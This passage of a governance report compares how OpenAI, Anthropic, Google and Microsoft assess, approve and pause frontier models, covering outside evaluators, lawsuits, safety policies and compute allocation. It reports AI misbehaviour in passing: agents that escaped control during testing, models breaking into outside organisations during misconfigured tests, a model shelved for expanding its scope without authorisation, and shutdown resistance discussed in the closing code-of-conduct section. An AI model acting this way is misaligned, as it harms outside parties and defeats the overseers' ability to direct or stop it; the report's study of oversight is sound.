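These terms are better than those of the summer pilot. In that pilot, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose that it had done so. Transluce still cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders have the least information about.

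Critics also objected to the limits on the assessors' access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that there are no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

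Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a company should not choose so much of what its assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI supported part of the criticism in a footnote to its own announcement, where it acknowledged that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Balesni said assessors were already negotiating over small improvements in access during the week he left. The dismissals therefore probably did not cause the restrictions, though they may make employees more cautious about helping the assessors.

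The four projects are mostly about how models behave. According to thezvi, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. So an assessor could find that a test was weak without learning whether leaders had ignored the SAG's advice about it. Transluce may come closer to checking OpenAI's practices in a second study, planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

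### California goes to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had helped set the terms of October 2025, sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reported. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not confirmed attacks.

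OpenAI said the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told reporters that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

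Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests its models, civil penalties, and the surrender of any profits from unlawful conduct. If he wins, a judge could impose limits that neither Altman nor the board could waive. He is suing the Foundation as well as the business over what happened when no one stopped a release, which a Foundation committee has the power to do.

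## Who can hold back a model at Anthropic

Two people at Anthropic decide whether the company's models are safe enough to develop and release: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually receive the decision afterwards. The board could still overrule or dismiss Amodei. But unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, no committee at Anthropic has explicit power under the company's published rules to halt a release.

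Most of these rules are in Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in a version that took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's October prospectus explains who elects the board. Both documents are good evidence of formal authority. There is less evidence of how people have used it, and most of it comes from Anthropic.

### Who writes, challenges and approves the risk assessment

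Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of writing a full risk assessment for every release. The report covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than their predecessors. Anthropic's specialists test the models and draft the report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments.

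Amodei and the officer receive the report and the internal criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release can go ahead, then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the Trust. Fama and Jensen wanted boards to hear from subordinates as well as top managers. This rule partly does that, because directors can read the staff's objections for themselves.

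Between reports, Anthropic publishes a shorter analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. The policy does not require the board or the Trust to see this analysis before people start using the model, though Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly.

The officer's duties include approving development and release decisions, proposing changes to the policy, reviewing major contracts for consistency with it, and overseeing whether safety work gets enough resources. It is less clear what happens if the officer wants to stop a release and Amodei does not. The rule that the two "make the ultimate determination" could mean that both must approve, which would give the officer a veto, or that they discuss the decision and the chief executive's view prevails.

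Anthropic's employees are entitled to more information than OpenAI's, who can ask for a summary. At least 200 people must receive the complete Risk Report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a version with few omissions. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the complete report. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the material had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The company had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, so that minimum of 200 is less than 4% of the staff.

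Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly summary of these reports. If a report concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The procedure only covers breaches, so an employee who thinks Amodei followed every step but made the wrong decision has to persuade him or find a sympathetic director.

### When the board and the Trust must approve

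A Risk Report needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model's dangers matter less because other developers' models already create similar ones. Suppose rival models give an amateur a 2% chance of making a dangerous weapon, and Anthropic's new model would raise it to 2.1%. Amodei would need both bodies to agree before he could rely on the increase looking small, since the total is still alarming.

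The rule rightly covers the marginal argument, since any company in a race can say that its rivals are just as dangerous. But whether the rule applies depends on how the executives describe their own reasoning. If they conclude that the total risk is low, they don't need the marginal argument or the Trust's approval. This makes an independent check on the level of risk more valuable.

### How the Trust chooses directors

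The Trust's five trustees vote together through a single share that pays them nothing and they cannot sell. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that they directly elect three of the seven directors. Other stockholders elect another three, and the founders hold most of those votes. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must approve that director's appointment or removal.

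The Trust's majority depends on the seventh director, who casts the deciding vote if the Trust's three directors want to delay a model and the three elected by stockholders do not. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but the founders' committee must consent to the choice and to any replacement.

The founders vote through a company with seven members, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven controls a single share that carries 50.1% of the voting power on most matters. Four people can therefore outvote all other stockholders combined in electing three of the directors. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row, the share disappears after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable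 Catastrophic AI Incident*.

Employees hold another class of shares, which carry votes on a narrow set of issues. The number of votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. As thezvi pointed out, founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, and that power most likely comes from these shares. The Trust is well protected against outside investors who would like to weaken it, but less so against the people who run the company and work there, whose decisions it might want to stop.

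### Why electing directors is not the same as blocking a release

If Anthropic releases a model that the trustees think is dangerous, they can complain to the directors they elected, but those directors need a fourth vote before the board can order Amodei to withdraw it. If one of those directors refuses to help, the trustees can replace that director, but the replacement then has to review the case. Customers could have been using the model for weeks by the time the board acts, and withdrawing it would not undo any harm they had already done with it.

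The Trust's power to change part of the board may work better before Amodei approves anything than afterward, because it gives him a reason to take the Trust's concerns seriously. Outsiders can't easily see this influence, so it is hard for them to tell whether executives respect the Trust or ignore it.

In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic also made the regular briefings a formal requirement. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, these changes make the trustees more likely to understand a proposal well enough to form their own view, but do not let them stop anything. The board needs only to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so the trustees could lose these powers unless enough directors defended them.

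Choosing good directors and judging dangerous models take different skills. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined the Trust in 2026. To thezvi, the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the Trust could hold Anthropic accountable on safety only to a limited extent.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped in February 2026

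Anthropic's earlier policies committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, if the company could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry to keep catastrophic risks low, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay a model, but only under certain conditions.

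| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safety measures | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
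| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A rival is close behind and has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the kind of race that people worried about AI safety fear most. The promise in the first row also ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress could end a delay even if Anthropic's model was just as dangerous as before.

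"Highly capable" is a demanding condition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls it a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets it if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic takes this to mean double the earlier rate, or two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, the doubled rate would bring

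9 × 9 = 81-fold

improvement in a year.

Anthropic clarified in July that AI's contribution does not count unless overall progress speeds up. Suppose other sources of progress slowed, so that yearly improvement would fall from ninefold to threefold without AI, and AI's contribution brought it back to ninefold. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress, since a ninefold improvement equals two successive threefold improvements, but the condition would not be met because Anthropic wants to detect progress that keeps accelerating, and here it is steady. Even so, an AI system could be doing much of the work of building its successor before any of the promises about "highly capable" models applied.

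### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' objections

Anthropic describes the decision to pause as a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

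Whether a pause backfires depends on how much it helps the rivals. In an invented example, Anthropic's models add 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and those of two rivals add 3 points each, for a total of 7. If Anthropic pauses, its own point disappears, but customers and researchers may move to the rivals and increase the risk from their models. The total rises to 7.2 if each rival's contribution grows to 3.6 points, but falls to 6.4 if each grows only to 3.2. The break-even point is 3.5. Anthropic has a financial reason to believe that a pause would increase the total risk, but nobody can measure the real numbers well enough to know whether it would.

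Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who works on AI policy, objects that Anthropic's policy rewrite abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also objects that the separate framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Other critics complained that Anthropic employees had personally assured them that the old policy was an explicit commitment.

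Anthropic had been criticised before for revising a promise. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model needed the third. When Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the third level in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the fourth was still undefined. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy, and that the current policy did define the dangerous abilities that would require the fourth level. Obsolete acknowledged this but noted that the original promise had also included detailed warning signs.

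In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and its policy now states that it would "strongly consider" doing so even in cases its promises do not cover. Anthropic can cite this language if it wants to pause, but the language doesn't require it to, so employees and the public can't use it to hold the company to a pause.

The rewrite did bring more disclosure. Anthropic must now admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms and explain why it believes the benefits justify those risks. GovAI thinks this lets the company signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. A regulator could use such an admission, but the admission would not itself hold back the model.

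### Mythos Preview and the pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic has held models back even when these rules did not require it to. In 2026 it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Replying to Calvin, Amodei cited the delay of Mythos as one of several decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. For instance, a restricted release also saves scarce chips and can advertise a model's power.

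Amodei and the officer had the formal authority to restrict Mythos Preview. As far as is publicly known, neither the board nor the Trust made them do it. The current policy has no threshold for hacking ability, so none of its specific promises would apply to a model that was dangerous only as a hacking tool. Executives would have to rely on their general discretion to hold back such a model.

The pauses that summer followed incidents, disclosed by Anthropic in July, in which its models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In a letter to Congress, the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to thezvi's summary of Calvin's criticisms, it later backed away from that explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted at the end of August, Anthropic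 said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It does not appear to have said publicly who ordered the pauses or the transfer. The officer would normally have to approve the pauses as development decisions. The transfer is closer to a budget decision, which Amodei could make without a safety finding.

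The 150 engineers were about 3% of the company's staff. Anthropic's revenue over the 12 months to September was about $6.6 million per employee, so 150 average employees account for roughly $1 billion in revenue a year. The transfer probably cost much less than that, because existing products keep selling when some of their engineers move to other work. Anthropic mostly gave up new features and the later sales they would have brought. Part of the work may have paid for itself, since business customers care about reliability and privacy too.

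These measures partly pass the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Anthropic did stop something, but no named person is publicly responsible for the decision. The evidence for the pauses also comes from Anthropic itself.

### Amodei's call to slow the frontier

On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes that AI companies admit independent evaluators, coordinate with one another on the pace of progress, and support cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the company will not slow down by itself and that it wants the other two steps to apply across the industry.

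Amodei already has the formal authority to slow Anthropic's own research. His proposal follows the same reasoning as the February rewrite, that a pause by one company achieves little and may do harm. Whether Anthropic slows down therefore depends on rivals he does not control. If they refuse to coordinate, Anthropic keeps its evaluators but does not slow its research.

### What METR can see and publish

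Anthropic took the first step in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The six researchers have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks.

Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture from METR, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. The first two exclusions would be normal in an audit of any company. Withholding architecture details is more awkward, because a model's design can affect how easily people can follow its reasoning. METR might therefore see that a model had become harder to monitor without learning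 why.

METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is somewhat generous because Anthropic chose METR, while banks cannot choose their supervisors. Experts told Reuters that this choice concerned them.

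Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators study a narrow subject and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may dispute in public. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. OpenAI's embedded assessors, announced a month later, face tighter limits on repeating what employees tell them.

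The first substantial disagreement came in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of the models it had on 15 July. METR agreed that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic normally decides whether its models have crossed a threshold, and its duties can depend on the answer. For example, it must obtain a full external review if a model counts as "highly capable" and the public Risk Report leaves out important information. METR, an outsider with access to internal data, can now dispute such a judgment in public but cannot reverse it. The redaction terms for this review were also looser for Anthropic than those it described in October. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could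 disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

### Chips for customers and chips for research

The split that Tom's Hardware calculated for the first half of 2026 works out to at most about $2.4 billion for serving customers and at least $5.9 billion for training, research and internal use. Brockman has described who decides the split at OpenAI, but nobody at Anthropic is publicly known to have done the same.

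According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models help build better models, and the prospectus warns that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not succeed. Calvin criticises the company for spending heavily on compute to speed up AI research. Safety researchers share the research budget with colleagues whose work is meant to produce the ability that would trigger Anthropic's strictest promises, so the large share of computing power that goes to research does not show that safety has priority.

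Customers also put more pressure on Anthropic than their share of the chips suggests. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging customers for what they use, so its income falls as soon as they use its models less. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, but thezvi considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thinks part of the reason is that its models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical use.

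### Compute contracts and the stock market listing

Anthropic has promised to pay for chips many years ahead. It plans to spend $111 billion with Google, at least $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. It has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, and up to $86 billion to two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, for the use of Nvidia chips. From December, the monthly payments to SpaceXAI alone will exceed half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

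But the company has a large reserve. At the end of June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, most of the money it had ever raised. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, the cloud commitments that the Wall Street Journal counted would cost between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. The reserve would cover two to three years of those payments without any revenue, or less if thezvi's higher estimate is more accurate. A pause of several weeks would be expensive, but it would not threaten the company's survival. Executives who claim that the company cannot afford a pause would have to mean that it would lose customers or its technical position.

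Anthropic began preparing to sell shares to the public well before it had this reserve. By December 2025 it had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to help, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). It filed a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and made it public in late October. Mint reported that Anthropic hoped to raise roughly $100 billion, and that people familiar with the matter expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

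Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that the company's structure may lead it to make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The prospectus also warns that a catastrophic AI incident could cause damage too large to insure, which gives shareholders who take the warning seriously a financial reason to want dangerous models held back.

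Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes costly. Public shareholders could not outvote the founders if Amodei withheld a profitable model, but they could sell their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for chips and reduce the value of its employees' stock. The founders have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, which gives them less personal reason to worry about the share price, but Anthropic would still have to pay for chips.

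## How Google and Microsoft divide chips and approve models

Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic and also build models that compete with Claude. They have to divide their computing power among outside customers, their own products and their own researchers, so researchers at either company can lose chips to a rival such as Anthropic.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, has explained to investors in some detail how the company divides its chips. Google has disclosed less, and most of the evidence comes from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its quarterly results.

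### Microsoft serves Copilot first

Microsoft rents out computing power through its cloud service, Azure. It also sells AI assistants called Copilot for office work, programming and other jobs, and develops its own models under the name MAI.

When Hood took questions about the latest quarter on 28 January 2026, one analyst said investors were worried because capital spending was growing faster than they had expected, and Azure perhaps a little slower. According to the transcript from Microsoft (2026), Hood answered that new chips go first to the growing use of Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and product development, and that Azure customers get the rest.

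She suggested that investors treat the Azure forecast as a guide to how much capacity Microsoft had allocated to Azure. Customers wanted more capacity than they got, so Azure's growth partly reflected how much managers had decided to leave for it.

The order can't apply to every chip, and it probably covers only those that no customer has reserved. Hood also said that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying, the chips that do most AI work, were already under contract for most of their useful lives. OpenAI alone accounted for about 45%, or roughly $280 billion, of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of contracted sales, and Microsoft can hardly tell it to wait until Copilot has enough chips.

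### What Azure gave up

Microsoft reported 39% growth for Azure. Hood said growth "would have been over 40" if all the GPUs that came online in the second half of 2025 had gone to Azure.

Later figures give a rough idea of the money involved. Azure's revenue for the year to June 2026 passed $100 billion, up 41%, according to the July call transcript from Microsoft (2026). Revenue in the previous year was therefore about $71 billion, or $18 billion a quarter, and each extra percentage point of growth was worth about

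$18 billion × 1% = $180 million a quarter.

Hood's "over 40" could mean growth of 41% or 45%. Compared with the actual 39%, growth of 41% would have brought in about $360 million more, and growth of 45% about $1.1 billion more. Even the larger sum is only a little over 1% of Microsoft's $81.3 billion revenue for the quarter.

The estimate covers everything Microsoft kept for itself, and Hood did not separate research from Copilot. Copilot had 15 million paid office seats, so Microsoft recovered part of what Azure gave up through subscriptions. But chips that came online in December had only a few weeks to generate revenue, so the same chips would cost Azure more over a full quarter.

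Outsiders cannot check Hood's estimate, and she had an incentive to present disappointing growth as a choice. But she was speaking to investors, who can sue over false statements, so she was probably right that Azure would have grown faster.

The slowdown hurt Microsoft's share price, which fell more than 5% in after-hours trading that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%* (2026). A 5% fall removes $50 billion for every $1 trillion a company is worth. Investors were also reacting to capital spending, so the division of chips can't explain the whole fall. Still, an executive who watches the share price will think that using chips internally costs far more than the lost Azure revenue.

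Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the split on the same call. He said Microsoft did not want to "maximize just one business" but wanted the best lifetime value across all its businesses, and that computing power was also research spending. He had argued similarly the previous October, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, saying that Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run, and that he felt better the day after each time it turned business away. Brockman, by contrast, told OpenAI staff in his December memo to plan around six months.

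### Research that frees chips

Some of Microsoft's research frees chips for its customers. On the July call, Nadella said that an MAI image model had cut GPU costs in PowerPoint by up to 84%. If cost is proportional to the number of chips, an 84% cut would mean that a feature that had needed 10,000 chips needed only 1,600, and Microsoft could rent out the other 8,400. Hood said that when engineers free capacity this way, Azure sells it within the quarter.

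These are Microsoft's own figures, and "up to" means that the typical saving was smaller. But they show why a finance chief might approve research into models that need fewer chips even during a shortage, since she can count the chips it frees. Research into whether a model will obey its operators doesn't free any chips and may use more.

Azure has since grown faster, and Microsoft has kept its own models. Azure's sales rose 48% in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). In July, Hood had said that demand still exceeded supply, so the three groups were still competing for chips.

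It is unclear who settles disputes between them. In January Hood discussed what would have happened "if I had taken the GPUs" and given them to Azure. She may not have meant "I" literally, but the phrase suggests that, as finance chief, she has more influence over chips than Friar appeared to have at OpenAI.

### Pichai's weekly hour on chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in an April 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that he spends an hour each week on detailed decisions about who gets the chips. The main claimants are Search, Google Cloud (which rents out computing power) and Google DeepMind (which builds the Gemini models). All three are part of Alphabet, so Pichai most likely settles the disputes that they can't settle themselves.

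Pichai's hour a week is little time for decisions this large. Alphabet expects capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026, or nearly $4 billion for each of those hours, although some of that money pays for buildings and power. Aghion and Tirole would expect an overloaded superior to rely on whoever prepares the options. Judging by the titles on Google's *Featured authors* page, two likely candidates are Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect, and Amin Vahdat, chief technologist for AI and infrastructure. Their titles do not prove that either man divides the chips.

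Google Cloud has a strong claim on the company's chips. Pichai said in the spring that half of Google's capital spending was going towards Cloud, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. Cloud revenue grew 82% in the second quarter and its backlog reached $514 billion, according to CRN's *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*. By the end of September the backlog was $561 billion. Anthropic is one of the Cloud customers that compete with DeepMind for chips.

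Alphabet's accounts make the contest look more one-sided than it is. In the third quarter, Cloud reported an operating profit of $11.1 billion. Alphabet separately reported a loss of $7.66 billion on "Alphabet-level activities", which it attributed mainly to AI research and development, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. Renting out a chip through Cloud therefore adds to a reported profit, while using it for shared research adds to a reported loss. Yet some of Cloud's profit depends on that research, because Cloud sells access to Gemini.

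Google has also begun selling TPU systems outright, so it can't take those chips back as it can rented ones when a contract ends. Meanwhile, it rents capacity from other cloud companies, and its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects this to reduce profit margins in the near term.

Google can limit the cost of research by renting chips from other companies. In a hypothetical example, a Cloud customer pays $4 an hour for a chip that DeepMind also wants, and Google can rent a substitute for $3. If Google gives its own chip to DeepMind and serves the customer with the substitute, the research costs Google $3 an hour instead of $4 in lost revenue. This only works while other companies have suitable chips to rent out.

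Outsiders do not know what share of the chips DeepMind receives, whether safety research has its own share, or who attends Pichai's meetings. They also do not know whether Google has a rule for weighing a Cloud contract against a training run, or whether Pichai decides each case individually.

### Google DeepMind's safety councils

Google DeepMind has two safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. The AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable future systems. Google as a whole also has a Trust and Compliance Council.

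Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out what these councils may do. The February 2025 version defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards, and lower alert thresholds that serve as early warnings. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff prepare a response plan for the councils to review and approve. The framework lists all three councils, joined by "and/or", as examples of bodies that might do this, so it doesn't specify which of them must approve a particular model's plan or what happens if they disagree.

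The AGI Safety Council also periodically reviews how Google applies the framework. These reviews do not by themselves give the council the power to stop a model.

Google's councils have the most power over a model that has reached a critical level. Staff must write a safety case, and Google may make the model generally available only after the appropriate governance body finds the case adequate. On paper, this is a stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only advises. But Google's councils are internal, and their members include executives who share responsibility for DeepMind's success. Fama and Jensen would see only a partial separation between the people who propose a release and those who approve it.

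A later version of the framework, from September 2025, extended safety-case reviews to some large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Google has revised it several times, so the councils' roles may have changed since 2025. No council is publicly known to have blocked a Gemini release.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users of the Gemini app within days. It did not publish a model card, the document that summarises a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. The card was six pages long, and critics complained that it contained too little about the tests.

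Google's explanation was that the March release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model's safety and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published the card before general availability, which came in June.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that 16 companies made in May 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had checked the model.

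The late card does not show that Google skipped its tests or that a council failed to approve the release. The "experimental" label is a more serious problem. The framework required an approved safety case before general availability, so a model that anyone could use might not need one if it was labelled experimental. Whoever chose the label could then also decide whether a council had to approve the release. OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had a similar weakness.

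### Microsoft's executives make the final decision

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to executives. It applies to the company's most advanced models and to other companies' models that Microsoft has substantially retrained. Retraining counts as substantial if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If Microsoft doesn't know that amount, it assumes 10²⁵ calculations, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

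Staff first test a model's general skills, such as reasoning and software engineering, and repeat these tests at several stages of training and at least every six months. If a model does very well, they assess it more deeply for specific dangers and rate it low, medium, high or critical. If the rating is high or critical, staff must add safeguards and test the model again until the rating falls to medium or low.

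They then send the results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance or their delegates. Staff must argue in the recommendation that the safeguards are adequate, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release it securely. The officers or their delegates make the final decision and must judge whether staff prepared the case in good faith. The framework does not name these decision-makers, so it would not meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' call for a named person to own each decision.

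If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause development and deployment until safeguards improve. Unlike Anthropic's promise to delay, this one doesn't depend on how close rivals are. Rivals can still affect the outcome, because Microsoft's assessors also consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is already available. A dangerous model that anyone can download could therefore lower the risk rating of a Microsoft model.

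The promise is weakest for loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The events of 2026 suggest this may be the risk for which Microsoft most needs the promise. The framework tracks this risk, but Microsoft has not set thresholds for it and writes that it is still researching how to test for it and how much of it to accept. Executives could still pause a model that behaved like OpenAI's escaped agents, but they would have to decide for themselves how much misbehaviour was too much.

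### Internal audit

Microsoft's framework is subject to independent internal audit and oversight by the board. Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and they report to the board instead of to the managers they check. This is monitoring in Fama and Jensen's sense, and it usually happens after a decision.

An auditor could, for example, take the files on ten releases and check whether each recommendation was complete before the launch date, whether the delegate who signed it had the authority to, and whether anyone had changed a rating without new evidence. She could find that a test took place a week after the release without being an expert on biological weapons, but she would need specialists on her staff to tell the board whether the test was any good.

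The commitment, which takes up part of one sentence, does not specify how often auditors must examine the framework, whether they can see test results, or whether Microsoft will publish their findings. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. Their reports could help auditors know where to look. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) says that the company strengthened its pre-release reviews this year. An audit could show whether the stronger reviews had changed any decisions.

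### A code of conduct for the models

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds the MAI models, published a draft code of conduct for them and invited six weeks of public comment. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the code prohibits the models from doing four things: resisting correction or shutdown, expanding their scope without authorisation, adopting goals that nobody gave them, and hiding their reasoning from human auditors.

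The second prohibition covers the fault that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Microsoft could use the code as a release test and withhold any model that broke one of the four rules. This would give Microsoft at least a rough standard for loss of control, which its framework lacks.

Someone would still have to decide what "never" means in practice. Suppose a model passes 1,000 shutdown tests without resisting once. Its true rate of resistance could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time:

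0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If customers then gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could resist 3,000 times. No number of tests can bring the possible rate to zero, so a person has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Rosenbacke and colleagues say the shutdown rule is the right one for the machine, but ask who holds the switch and who decides to use it. For Microsoft, the closest published answer is the unnamed executive officers.

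### Whether a rich parent helps

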